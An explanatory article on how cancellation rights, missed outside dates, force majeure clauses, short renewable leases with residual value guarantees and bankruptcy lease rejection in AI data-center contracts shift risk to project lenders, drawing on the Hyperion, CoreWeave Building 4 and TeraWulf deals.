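# Cancellation rights, exit clauses and force majeure in AI data-center contracts: how they shift risk to lenders

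## Why a data-center loan depends on the customer's contract

Companies that build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) pay for them largely with borrowed money. In autumn 2026 that money became harder to raise, according to more than 30 bankers, asset managers and private equity executives interviewed for *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. One key reason was investors' worry about clauses that let a large customer cancel or leave early. The worry had deepened in September, when the cloud company Oracle sent a force majeure notice seeking to delay payments if a New Mexico campus runs late. A force majeure clause excuses or delays performance when a listed event beyond a party's control prevents it.

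By late November 2026, borrowers worldwide had issued $599 billion of AI-related debt that year, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). Most of it came from investment-grade borrowers, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, and the total covers much more than loans on single data centers. Borrowing has grown because even the richest technology companies are running short of spare cash. Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, five of the "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud and internet companies), rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites a projection of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would for the first time exceed the cash that their operations bring in.

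### The chain of payments

AI companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, buy much of their computing power from cloud companies. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's survey of the sector, *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026), lists OpenAI agreements to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, $38 billion from Amazon and $22 billion from CoreWeave.

Oracle then needs buildings with enough power and cooling to run the chips, and it leases many of these buildings from project companies. A project company is a separate legal entity that owns one project, signs its contracts and owes its debt. The developer, which is the firm that builds and owns the data center, usually sets up the project company with outside investors. The project company borrows from banks or bondholders, builds the data center, and uses most of the rent from its tenant, Oracle, to pay its lenders.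 Oracle's commitment to lease the New Mexico campus helped the developers borrow around $18 billion from about 20 banks in 2025, as Peck reported in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (2026).

Credit is the reason OpenAI doesn't sign the lease itself. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had no public credit rating in March 2026, and Van Nieuwerburgh judged that neither could support large infrastructure loans on its own. Buying through a hyperscaler lets them rely on its credit instead. The project company can demand rent from Oracle whether or not OpenAI has paid Oracle, which protects the banks. That protection is limited because Oracle's ability to pay depends partly on OpenAI's payments.

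The chain is shorter at Hyperion, a campus under construction in Louisiana, where Meta will be both the tenant and the user of the computing. Meta owns 20 percent of the venture behind the campus, and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the rest. The venture's financing company, Beignet, raised about $27 billion of debt in October 2025.

### Non-recourse debt and the thin margin behind it

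Project companies usually borrow on a non-recourse basis, which means lenders can collect only from the project company and its assets, not from its owners. If one campus fails, the owners lose their stake in it but keep their other assets.

Holders of the $18 billion in corporate bonds that Oracle sold in September 2025 have a claim on Oracle as a whole for as long as the debt lasts. Banks that finance a campus leased to Oracle have no such claim, because Oracle owes only what the lease requires, and owes it to the project company rather than to the banks. If a clause lets Oracle shorten the lease, it also shortens the time during which Oracle's payments can help repay the loan.

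Beignet's debt paid a yield of 6.58 percent. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that this was at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid on comparable bonds of its own, which amounts to more than $5 billion of extra interest over the life of the debt. Only part of that premium can be compensation for the risk that Meta leaves, because investors also demand a higher yield for debt that is complicated or hard to sell.

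Project companies borrow most of what they spend. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for the power supply, and $5.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment. Hyperscalers tend to buy the equipment with their own money, while outside lenders fund the building and power supply, often for 70 to 80 percent of the cost. The project company would then owe roughly $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion. At Hyperion, debt is about 90 percent of the project's value.

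To judge whether a project can carry such a debt, lenders calculate a debt service cover ratio, which is the project's yearly income divided by its yearly interest and principal payments:

debt service cover ratio = yearly income ÷ (yearly interest + yearly principal)

At a ratio of 1, all of the project company's income goes to the lenders. Below 1, the company must draw on reserves, find new money or default. Hyperion has $1.12 for every $1 due, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's work. The finance professor Schmedders (2026) calls this figure "wafer-thin" in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*. At that ratio, a project can lose just under 11 percent of its income before it can no longer cover its debt payments (1 − 1/1.12 ≈ 0.107).

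Despite the thin ratio, 12 cents may be enough if the rent is certain. Hyperscalers frequently sign "triple-net" leases, under which the tenant pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, so the landlord faces few unexpected costs. But the ratio is calculated on the assumption that the rent will be paid, so a lender who doubts the lease can't rely on it.

### From construction loan to long-term bonds

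A project company traditionally borrows twice. The first loan is a construction loan from banks, often a "mini-perm" of two to five years. It pays for the building work and covers the first years of operation. The $18 billion loan in New Mexico is a four-year mini-perm, as is a $38 billion package for two Oracle-linked data centers in Texas and Wisconsin. According to Quinn Emanuel, both cost about 2.5 percentage points more than the risk-free rate.

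A data center doesn't earn back its cost in four years, so the project company has to refinance the loan when it falls due. It usually does this with a longer-term bond, either an asset-backed security, which pays investors from a pool of income such as rents, or a commercial mortgage-backed security, which pays them from a pool of property loans. The data-center developer Switch, for example, arranged in March 2024 to issue up to $15 billion of asset-backed securities and had sold about $3.5 billion by October 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

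This second borrowing normally requires a tenant who is already paying. But Quinn Emanuel notes that lenders have made many data-center loans on "booked-but-not-billing" terms, counting rent that a tenant has promised but won't start paying until the building opens.

Refinancing also depends on whether the bond markets can absorb the debt. Scott Wilcoxen, who heads digital infrastructure investment banking at JPMorgan, said in Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) that deals had outgrown the markets for asset-backed securities, commercial mortgage-backed securities and privately placed project bonds, and that "It's going to take all of them." Later figures support his view. 金融界 reported in late October 2026 that data centers had raised about $22 billion that year from asset-backed and commercial mortgage-backed securities combined. That is not much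 more than the New Mexico loan alone.

Some projects now sell long-term bonds before construction instead of taking out a bank loan. Hyperion's bonds date from 2025 and mature in 2049, while Meta's first lease starts in 2029. In PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026), Arun, a critic of the sector, accepted that bond sales had delayed the "maturity wall", the pile of loans coming due that had been Arun's greatest worry. Such deals reduce the risk of a failed refinancing, but bondholders now have money in the project during construction and then depend on the same tenant for two decades.

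### Syndication

Banks that arrange a loan as large as $18 billion don't want to hold all of it, so they syndicate it, selling parts to other lenders, which frees them to make new loans. They have had a lot of data-center debt to sell, because data centers accounted for about $170 billion of the roughly $950 billion in project finance lending worldwide in 2025, up 57 percent from the year before.

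Banks have not always been able to sell this debt. JPMorgan and Japan's MUFG spent months trying to spread the $38 billion Texas and Wisconsin loan package among more lenders, and some banks reportedly offered their share at a discount to buyers outside banking. The loans had become so large that individual banks were reaching their internal limits on exposure to a single risk, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, which cites Financial Times reporting.

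This means more parties scrutinize the customer's contract. The arranging bank may accept a cancellation right because it knows the tenant well, but it still has to find an insurer or a fund that will accept it too. If it can't, the loan stays on the bank's books.

### Why lenders look to the lease before the building

If a data-center borrower defaults, its lenders can normally sell the land and the building, just as a mortgage lender can sell a house, but they have less reason to count on that right.

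AI data centers are hard to reuse, partly because of their size. A 200-megawatt campus uses about as much electricity in a year as 170,000 American households. Hyperion will have around ten times that capacity, and only a handful of companies could fill it. The buildings also have cooling, wiring and layouts designed for dense racks of AI chips, and Quinn Emanuel describes converting them to general cloud computing as expensive and complex. Location can also limit reuse. The investment firm KKR has been avoiding data centers in remote places for fear that nobody will have another use for them when the lease ends, according to people familiar with its thinking.

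The chips give lenders little security. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, puts the average chip life at around seven years and notes that some people expect as little as three. Debt that runs to 2049 will outlast several generations of chips. In many leased data centers, the tenant owns the chips and would take them when it left.

A data center is likely to be worth least when the lenders need to sell it, because a drop in demand for AI computing that led the tenant to leave would also make the few companies able to replace it cut back. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that hyperscalers own many data centers outright and could respond to a slump by moving work out of leased buildings and into their own. A vacant campus might still find a taker quickly, since sites with a working power connection are scarce and a new one can take years to obtain. Cleary Gottlieb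 reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley expects other companies to pick up any excess capacity, which is plausible if one tenant leaves for reasons of its own but much less so if demand has dropped.

Rating agencies appear to see the debt in much the same way. Standard & Poor's rated Beignet's debt A+, one notch below Meta itself. Schmedders recounts that when the agency later changed its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for Beignet and for the company financing another Meta campus, in El Paso, Texas. Those two changes followed from Meta's prospects and did not require a problem at either site.

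### Leases and compute contracts

AI debt can be backed by two quite different kinds of contract. One is a lease of powered space, in which the landlord supplies a building with electricity and cooling (a "powered shell") and the tenant brings its own chips. The landlord's lenders are then exposed to the building and the tenant, and only indirectly to the ageing of the chips.

Under a compute contract, the customer buys the use of the chips themselves. The seller is often a neocloud, a younger company that rents out AI chips, such as CoreWeave or Nebius. The seller buys the chips, sometimes with borrowed money, and has to recover their cost before they go out of date. Unlike a landlord, it must keep the chips running as well as provide the space.

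Lenders to companies like CoreWeave take the chips and the customer contracts as security. CoreWeave borrowed $7.5 billion this way in 2024, at a variable rate that averaged about 11 percent. The customer's credit rating affects how much they will lend. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), citing filed documents, reports that CoreWeave's lenders cap loans at 90 cents on the dollar against an investment-grade customer's contract and at 75 cents against anyone else's.

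Many neoclouds rent space in a developer's building under one contract and sell computing to their own customers under another. If a customer cancels its compute contract, the neocloud still owes rent but may no longer have the income to pay it. The developer's lenders can therefore be harmed by an exit clause in a contract that neither they nor the developer signed.

### Three ways for the income to fail

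Some contracts let the customer cancel if the building is late. One hedge fund told 金融界 that it had recently turned down a data-center deal because the other party could withdraw once the project was more than three months behind. Cleary Gottlieb warns that delays from outside causes can trigger such rights even when every contractor is experienced. If the customer cancels, the lenders are left with an unfinished or empty building and whatever cancellation fee the contract requires the customer to pay.

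A customer can also leave without breaching its contract by declining to renew when the term ends. Meta's arrangement at Hyperion consists of five successive four-year leases, and at each renewal date Meta may give up all or part of the campus. If it does and the property sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. Compute contracts can also end before the loan is repaid. One of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it, so CoreWeave will need to renew those contracts or find new customers to finish repaying it.

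A customer may also keep the contract but pay late. Oracle's notice raised this possibility in New Mexico, where Oracle must still pay the rent. For a lender with a wide margin, late payment is the mildest of these problems, but for a project with a cover ratio of 1.12 and no reserves, about 39 days of missing rent in a year use up the whole margin. If the first payment is delayed, the construction loan still falls due on the date the banks set, and the project company has fewer months of rent to show the bond investors whose money it needs to repay the banks.

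## Cancellation rights in data-center leases

A tenant that signs a 15-year lease may have several rights to end it early. Lenders care about what triggers each right, whether the landlord can fix the problem first, and what the tenant pays to leave. Landlords and tenants usually keep these terms confidential, but Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025), a securities filing by a data-center developer, contains most of one lease. It covers Building 4, a 150-megawatt building in Ellendale, North Dakota, that Applied Digital's project company leased to CoreWeave in August 2025. Applied Digital redacted many of the day counts and all of the rent figures, but the filing still shows how the lease's exits work.

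### Termination for convenience

Termination for convenience lets a tenant end a lease without giving a reason. The tenant alone decides when to use this right, and the landlord cannot prevent it by fixing a breach. The risk to lenders therefore depends on the fee the tenant must pay to terminate.

CoreWeave may leave Building 4 for convenience only if it gives up the whole building. It must give notice, keep paying rent until the exit date, and pay a fee equal to 100 percent of the base rent scheduled for the rest of the term. The exit can't take effect until it has paid.

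On those terms, leaving would save CoreWeave little more than power and other running costs, and it would have to pay years of rent in advance. If it ran short of cash, it couldn't use the clause. Lenders could even be better off, provided their loan agreement sends the fee to them rather than to the project's owners.

Peter Bergan, a partner at the law firm Vinson & Elkins, told Facilities Dive (2026) that hyperscalers could once leave a lease by "writing a check for some amount of the rent". He sees those rights starting to disappear, because even a hyperscaler's landlord needs a loan to build. Cleary Gottlieb also reports that more aggressive termination rights have given way to balanced terms. In May 2026, for example, the developer Hut 8 announced a 15-year, $9.8 billion lease at its Beacon Point campus in Texas. Sriram (2026) reports that Hut 8's chief executive described the lease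 as take-or-pay, meaning that the tenant pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it, with "no termination for convenience".

### Missed outside dates

An outside date is the last date for delivery, after which the customer may cancel. At Building 4, late delivery first reduces the landlord's rent. Each of the six data halls has a target date, and if a hall is late, CoreWeave earns a credit for each day after an initial grace period. It deducts these credits from the first base rent due on that hall, so a delay reduces the project company's income even after the hall opens.

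If the landlord also misses the outside date, it must send CoreWeave a plan with a new deadline. CoreWeave then has a set number of days to cancel. If it doesn't, the lease continues while the landlord follows the plan, and the same process repeats if the landlord misses the new deadline. CoreWeave has no other remedy for late delivery, so it can't sue for lost business.

CoreWeave would owe no termination fee and no further payments if it used this exit, according to Applied Digital's *Form 8-K* (2025). The filing describes two earlier CoreWeave leases on the same campus, together worth about $7 billion.

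TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner that now builds data centers, disclosed its cancellation terms to bond investors in *Exhibit 99.1* (2025). Its tenant, the neocloud Fluidstack, may cancel a lease if the building is more than 180 days late, or more than 300 days late if force majeure is the cause. The 180-day period is about twice as long as the three-month period that led one hedge fund to turn down a deal in 2026.

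Google has given TeraWulf a backstop, a promise to pay if the tenant, Fluidstack, does not. But the backstop starts only when Fluidstack's lease starts, and only a missed payment or an insolvency can trigger it. If Fluidstack cancels because the building is late, bondholders lose the tenant and gain no claim on Google. TeraWulf has promised to supply the money needed to finish on time, but it warned that it might not have enough. Extra money also may not speed up a permit or the delivery of a scarce part.

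The landlord manages the construction but depends on suppliers and the local utility. Robbie Sovie of the developer T5 Data Centers complained to Bisnow, a property news site, that tenants wanted termination rights for utility delays even though "we don't control power". If a late transformer, for example, delays the building past the outside date, a tenant that still needs it can stay and collect its credits, while one whose plans have changed can leave without paying anything.

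Landlords have begun to resist this right too. Bergan told Facilities Dive that some will negotiate what happens after a missed date but won't let the tenant terminate, which hyperscalers have found hard to accept. Lenders don't want to close a loan on a lease that might end 18 months later.

### Outages, landlord defaults and damage

Once the building is running, a tenant can usually leave if the landlord breaches the lease and doesn't fix the breach. Data-center tenants often also negotiate the right to leave after repeated service failures, long outages, lost certifications, or a sale to a landlord without operating experience, according to the law firm Torys' *Watt's the difference?* (2026).

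These triggers can be short in contracts for small amounts of space. Bluebird Fiber's *Standard BBDC Service Description Network SLA* (2025), the provider's standard terms for customers who rent cabinets, lets a customer leave without penalty if Bluebird fails to restore power within 48 hours. The customer must give 30 days' notice, within five days of the outage, or lose the right to leave over that interruption. A lender to a multibillion-dollar campus would be unlikely to accept a 48-hour trigger.

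Building 4's general default clause is slower. CoreWeave must notify the landlord of the failure and allow a cure period. If the landlord can't finish the repair in that time, it still avoids default if it starts promptly and works diligently. After a default, CoreWeave must give another notice before it can leave, and the landlord can cancel that notice by fixing the problem before the notice period ends. CoreWeave pays no termination fee and may claim damages.

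After a fire or similar damage, CoreWeave may end the lease if repairs take more than 180 days and the damage either cuts its power below 90 percent of the contracted amount or prevents normal use of the building. It can do so within 30 days of receiving the landlord's repair estimate or, if it relies on the actual repair time, before day 210. The landlord can also end the lease if it expects repairs to take more than 180 days. Lenders therefore have a reason to watch the landlord, their own borrower, because if it prefers not to rebuild, it could end the lease that was meant to repay the loan.

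Tenants' limits on who may become their landlord can also make it harder for lenders to sell a failed project they have seized, because the buyer becomes the new landlord. The Building 4 lease lets the landlord pledge its interest to lenders. But unless CoreWeave agrees to the sale, a later buyer generally needs similar operating experience and sufficient assets, and must not compete with CoreWeave. These conditions could reduce the number of potential buyers.

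A lender can cause an exit by failing to sign a non-disturbance agreement, which tenants want because it commits the lender to honor the lease if it takes over the building. Building 4 already had a mortgage to the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui, and the lease includes a termination right tied to that bank's non-disturbance agreement. The landlord can remove this right by repaying the mortgage or getting the property released from it.

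### Prolonged force majeure

A force majeure clause often protects the landlord at first. In TeraWulf's leases, it delays Fluidstack's right to cancel by 120 days. After that, Fluidstack can cancel even though nobody is at fault.

Some leases also let the tenant leave if an event outside both parties' control, such as a long grid failure, stops the building from working for an agreed period after it has opened. The length of that period matters a great deal to lenders, because the landlord may have no way to fix the problem and the tenant can choose to leave once the period ends. At Building 4, the force majeure clause extends the time for most duties but not for payment. CoreWeave therefore can't use this clause to postpone rent, although it gets a rent reduction for space that fire damage makes unusable.

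### Giving back space or power

A tenant may want to keep a building but pay for less of it. Base rent at Building 4 is a monthly rate multiplied by the contracted kilowatts, and the six halls have equal capacity. If CoreWeave could return one hall, the base rent would fall by about 17 percent. A project with a margin as thin as Hyperion's could not lose that much rent and still pay its debt.

CoreWeave cannot give up only part of its space under its convenience clause, which applies only to the whole lease. Its three five-year extension options also cover all the space it rents at the time. A tenant that does have a right to reduce its space decides whether and when to use it, as with a right to leave for convenience, and lenders need to know the notice period and the fee per megawatt.

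Utilities can also reduce a campus's capacity, either by ordering it to use less electricity when the grid is short of power or by taking back capacity it has reserved but not used. Lenders may lose little if the lease limits the resulting rent reduction, but all the rental income is at risk if the lease lets the tenant leave.

### What a rated bond can tolerate

Exit rights also matter when the project company tries to replace its construction loan with a bond. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), by Clifford Chance, a law firm that advised on Hyperion's financing, argues that rating such a bond is in substance rating the lease. The strength of the tenant and of any guarantee sets the highest rating the bond can get, and the lease terms determine how close it can come to that rating.

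Clifford Chance calls termination for convenience a "non-starter" for a rated bond. The firm would allow termination, "if at all", only if the landlord has failed to cure a chronic or material default, or after prolonged force majeure. Even then, it says, the tenant should be able to give up only the affected phase and should pay a fee large enough to cover the outstanding debt.

Many tenants would find that test too strict, because a tenant that must repay the debt when its landlord defaults is in effect insuring the landlord's lenders. The Building 4 lease fails the test on two counts: CoreWeave can terminate for convenience, and it can cancel the entire lease for late delivery. The convenience right looks much less dangerous to bondholders in practice, since CoreWeave must first pay all the remaining base rent. The late-delivery right is riskier for them because CoreWeave can use it without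 paying anything.

Rating agencies also give little or no credit for renewals that the tenant can refuse. A project with a 15-year lease and several extension options therefore has to repay its debt within the 15 years, or at least reduce it to an amount it can refinance while some contracted rent is still due.

For smaller failures, Clifford Chance recommends reducing the rent and keeping the lease in force. Credits for poor service should have monthly and overall caps. When the grid operator orders a campus to use less power, the tenant should get a proportional, capped rent reduction but no right to cancel. In the arrangement safest for lenders, the tenant pays full rent and the project company uses it to pay its debt first. The company then pays the tenant's credit from what is left, before it pays the owners.

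The value of a better lease is harder to measure. Clifford Chance compares the bonds for Beacon Point with those for River Bend, a Louisiana project by the same developer. Investors accepted a yield about 0.2 percentage points lower at Beacon Point, where an investment-grade hyperscaler rents the space directly, than at River Bend, where a hyperscaler guarantees an unrated tenant. The firm doesn't treat the gap as proof that the lease made the difference, because the deals came about six weeks apart and had different protections against construction risk. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of any termination clause.

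Clifford Chance says developers can shape a lease to meet a target rating at no extra cost if they do so before signing. That may be true of the legal work, but a tenant that gives up a valuable exit right could well ask for lower rent or larger delay credits in return.

### Tenants who have left

DLA Piper's *Navigating hyperscale lease terms and termination rights* (2025) reported "several notable cases" that year in which tenants used termination rights or withdrew from major lease commitments. According to the law firm, these exits left developers with empty facilities and lenders with greater exposure. The paper named no tenants and gave no loss figures, so readers can't tell from it how common or costly such exits were.

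In the best-known example, Microsoft cancelled data-center leases in early 2025, which added to fears of a slowdown, according to the *Annual Sector Outlook* (2026) from Green Street, a property research firm. Around mid-year, competition among technology companies set off a new rush to lease, and demand reached record levels. A landlord that lost a tenant in the spring might have found another within months if its site had power.

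Fermi, which is developing a large campus in Texas, lost funding from a prospective tenant before the two companies had signed a lease. In December 2025 the tenant ended an agreement to provide up to $150 million toward construction, and Fermi's shares fell by more than a third, as BNN Bloomberg's *Data centre REIT Fermi tumbles 40% after potential customer backs out* (2025) reported. The companies had only a non-binding letter of intent for the lease, and the tenant had not paid any of the money, according to Converge Digest's *Fermi Faces Market Turbulence as First Project Matador Tenant Steps Back*. They continued to negotiate a lease. The case therefore illustrates the danger of counting on a tenant before it signs more than the risks of cancellation clauses.

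None of these accounts documents a lender losing money because a tenant cancelled a signed lease. But market conditions have been favorable to lenders while these clauses were tested. Facilities Dive reported that only 1.4 percent of capacity in the main US markets was vacant in the first half of 2026.

### Why tenants ask for these rights

Late delivery is a tenant's best argument for a right to cancel. *Activating the Colo Model* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that a tenant may have ordered equipment, hired contractors and promised computing to its own customers by the time the building is due. If a chip has a useful life of three to seven years, leaving it idle for six months also uses up 7 to 17 percent of that life. Morgan Lewis suggests combining tiered delay credits with termination rights to give both sides a reason to meet the date.

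Bishop and Kuschel (2026) write in *Data Center Lease Considerations* that tenants cannot tolerate interruptions, so they seek compensation, termination rights and the right to make repairs themselves in case of a long outage. But suitable sites are so hard to replace that some tenants also ask for the right to rebuild after a fire, even at their own expense. These tenants would much rather keep the building and want a termination right as a last resort.

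Demand is harder to predict over 15 years than over the two or three years it takes to build a data center. A tenant may need less computing than it expected, or need it somewhere else. New chips could require more power, stronger floors or different cooling. Bergan says nobody knows what a data center will look like in 15 years, and some landlords now build larger and stronger buildings than today's equipment needs.

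It is less clear why lenders should carry the risk that the tenant misjudged its own needs. The tenant knows more about its plans than lenders do, and it can often sublet. CoreWeave can bring its customers' equipment into Building 4 without asking the landlord. It needs the landlord's consent to sublet, but the landlord can't unreasonably withhold it. Subletting gives a tenant some flexibility while the landlord keeps receiving rent.

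### Rejection in bankruptcy

A lease cannot remove a bankrupt tenant's right to reject it as burdensome under section 365(a) of the US Bankruptcy Code. Section 502(b)(6) then limits the landlord's claim for the lost rent. Vulpio (2023), in *SDNY Revisits Rent Cap Calculations*, ranks this combination among the code's "most powerful one-two punches". The tenant needs the court's approval but not the landlord's, and it can reject the lease even if the landlord has not defaulted.

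The landlord can claim rent for one year or for 15 percent of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to three years. With 15 years left, the claim covers two and a quarter years of rent. The three-year maximum applies when at least 20 years remain, and the one-year minimum applies when fewer than about six years and eight months remain. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Congress capped these claims because a landlord demanding decades of rent could take most of the money available to other unsecured creditors.

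CoreWeave's lease for Building 3 was worth about $4 billion over roughly 15 years at signing. If the rent were level and CoreWeave rejected the lease in bankruptcy at the start of the term, bankruptcy law would cap the landlord's claim for lost rent at about $600 million. The landlord would probably collect less, because a bankrupt company rarely pays its unsecured creditors in full. A termination fee wouldn't avoid the cap. CoreWeave owes 100 percent of the remaining base rent if it chooses to leave the neighboring Building 4 while solvent, but the cap would still limit the landlord's claim if CoreWeave went bankrupt and rejected that lease.

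Courts disagree about how to measure the 15 percent. Some use the "time approach" and count the rent due during the first 15 percent of the remaining term. Others use the "rent approach" and take 15 percent of the total remaining rent. The results differ when rent rises over time. In an example from Mondaq's *Landlords Beware*, a lease has ten years left and the yearly rent climbs from $200,000 to $400,000. The cap is $300,000 under the time approach and $465,000 under the rent approach.

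Data-center rents often rise by a fixed percentage each year, so the choice matters here too. On a 15-year lease with 3 percent yearly increases, the rent approach would give the landlord about 22 percent more.

Bankruptcy judges in New York had used the rent approach since at least 1993. In *Cortlandt Liquidating LLC* (US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, 2023), Judge Wiles switched to the time approach, reasoning that "15 percent" stands between two periods of time and modifies the remaining term. A federal district court upheld the decision, according to Jones Day's *New York District Court* (2024). The Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2026) describes a wider shift toward the time approach. Jones Day's *Statutory Cap on Lease Rejection Damage Claims in Bankruptcy* (2026) still lists both methods as viable, so a cautious lender would assume whichever gives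 the smaller claim.

The cap applies only to losses from ending a lease of real property. The landlord can claim separately for rent the tenant already owed, and some courts have allowed uncapped claims for physical damage to the building. But the Cortlandt court applied the cap to the cost of cleaning up after the tenant (FindLaw).

A hyperscaler is very unlikely to put its whole business through bankruptcy to escape one lease. The risk is greater with a neocloud or a subsidiary with few assets, which is one reason lenders want a guarantee from a strong parent. In March 2026, new guarantees were added to CoreWeave's leases for Buildings 2 and 3, which Applied Digital judged favorable to its noteholders.

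If the guarantor goes bankrupt, the cap can also limit claims against it, as the district court held in Cortlandt. But a guarantor outside bankruptcy still owes what it promised, so TeraWulf's bondholders could seek payment from Google if Fluidstack became insolvent after its lease had started.

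## Short leases with renewal options and residual value guarantees

A tenant doesn't need a cancellation clause if its lease is short. It can sign for a few years with options to renew, and leave at the end of any term without giving a reason. Leaving then isn't a breach, so the landlord has no claim to rent for the years the tenant declined. For lenders, a short lease with renewal options works much like a long lease that the tenant may end for convenience every few years.

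Initial leases on large data centers used to run for 10 to 15 years. Some now run for four years because of fears that chips will go out of date and doubts about whether AI will make money, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). The debt has not become shorter to match, so lenders want a substitute for the rent that the tenant hasn't promised. At Meta's Hyperion campus, they have a residual value guarantee, which is the tenant's promise to cover a shortfall, up to a cap, if the property is worth less than an agreed sum when the tenant leaves.

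### The terms at Hyperion

Meta (2025) announced that Blue Owl's funds would pay 80% and Meta 20% of about $27 billion in development costs, matching their stakes in the venture. That sum covers the buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion of cash at the start, and Meta, which had contributed land and unfinished buildings, took out about $3 billion. Beignet issued $27.3 billion of debt, due in 2049, for the 2.064-gigawatt campus, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*.

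Meta has committed to far less rent than it would take to repay that debt. Its quarterly filing for March 2026 lists about $12.31 billion of rent under the initial four-year leases, or roughly $3.1 billion a year, and much of that will go toward interest. If Beignet repaid its debt in equal yearly installments over the 20 years the leases can run, at its 6.58 percent yield, it would still owe about $24 billion when the initial leases end in 2033. The real schedule may differ, but the bondholders need either Meta's renewals or another source of money.

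Lenders on other projects have avoided this position. In a Business Wire rating release on a different data center, the rating agency counted it as a strength that repaying the notes did not depend on a lease renewal.

At Hyperion, a residual value guarantee covers the gap between Meta's short lease commitments and the maturity of the bonds. Its total threshold starts at about $28 billion, slightly more than the original debt, and falls over time. The guarantee applies for the first 16 years of operation. Leases that start in 2029 would come up for renewal in 2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045, so the guarantee lasts until the final renewal decision. If Meta renews in 2045, its rent commitment runs until the bonds mature.

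Meta used the same design again in July 2026, when it announced a venture with the asset manager BlackRock for its one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas (Meta, 2026). As before, ownership is split 80 to 20 and the leases run for four years with four options to extend. The venture has $12.5 billion of debt and a guarantee with a threshold of about $13 billion.

### What happens if Meta leaves

Suppose that Meta decides in 2033 not to renew. Each property has its own lease and its own share of the threshold, so Meta owes a separate sum for each one it gives up:

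guarantee payment = threshold − value of the property (or zero, if the value is higher)

If one building is worth more than its threshold, the excess doesn't reduce what Meta owes on another that is worth less than its own. That helps the venture if Meta leaves several buildings at once. But Meta owes the money only if "certain other conditions" are met, and neither its announcement nor its filing lists them. Meta also pays the venture, not the bondholders, who depend on the financing contracts to receive the money.

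A hypothetical example shows where a guarantee can fall short. A project company owes its lenders $100 million when the tenant leaves, and an appraiser values the empty property at $60 million. Ignoring selling costs, the lenders receive the sale price plus the guarantee payment.

| Case | Threshold | Appraised value | Sale price | Tenant pays | Lenders recover | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
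| Threshold equals the debt | 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Threshold has fallen below the debt | 90 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| Buyer pays less than the appraisal | 100 | 60 | 45 | 40 | 85 | 15 |
| Contract limits the payment to 25 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 25 | 85 | 15 |

When the threshold has fallen below the debt, the lenders lose $10 million however little the property is worth, because the tenant would pay $90 million even if the property were worthless. A separate limit on the payment is much more dangerous for the lenders, because they bear every further dollar of decline once the tenant has paid its $25 million.

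Hyperion starts out close to the first case. Meta describes its payment as "capped", but it includes the full threshold in its maximum loss on the venture, which it put at $45.99 billion in March 2026. That suggests the threshold is the only cap. Bondholders could lose full coverage if the threshold falls faster than the debt. Meta discloses that the threshold falls but not by how much each year, although investors in the private bond sale presumably saw the schedule before they bought.

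The guarantee payment also depends on how the property is valued. Meta measures the shortfall from the property's "fair value", while Van Nieuwerburgh measures it from the actual sale price. The two should be about the same in a busy market. In a slump, a two-gigawatt campus might have only a handful of possible buyers, and an appraisal could be well above any real offer. Bondholders would bear the difference if the contract relied on the appraisal.

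Lenders could also have to wait for their money. Interest on $24 billion of debt at 6.58 percent comes to about $130 million a month. Unless Meta keeps paying rent until it settles the guarantee, or the project has enough in reserve, Beignet could miss debt payments even though it would eventually receive enough to repay the debt in full.

The guarantee discourages Meta from leaving when values are low. If the threshold were $25 billion in 2033 and the campus were worth $15 billion, leaving would cost Meta $10 billion. Renewing for another four years at the same rent would cost about $12.3 billion, but Meta would keep the use of the campus. A company with even a moderate need for computing would probably stay, but one with no use for the space would still have good reason to leave, because renewing would only postpone the guarantee payment while adding four years of rent.

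### Why Meta pays for a way out

Meta pays for Beignet's higher interest through the rent. *Yet More AI Bubble Worries, Now on Debt Side*, a critical Naked Capitalism blog post from late 2025, puts the premium on such deals at two to three percentage points. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates a premium of at least one point for Hyperion.

In return, Meta can wait until 2033 to decide whether it still wants the campus, when it will know much more about chips and demand than it did in 2025. It also keeps most of the obligation off its balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes.

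Under US accounting rules, a tenant records a liability for the lease term it has committed to, and adds renewals only once they are "reasonably certain". If Meta had signed a firm 20-year lease at the same yearly rent, it would have committed to about $62 billion and had to record the present value of that sum when the lease began. With four-year leases, its initial commitment is about $12.3 billion, which stays off the balance sheet until 2029. Likewise, Meta must record a liability for the guarantee only when a payment is "probable". By March 2026 it had recorded nothing because it judged that a payment was not probable.

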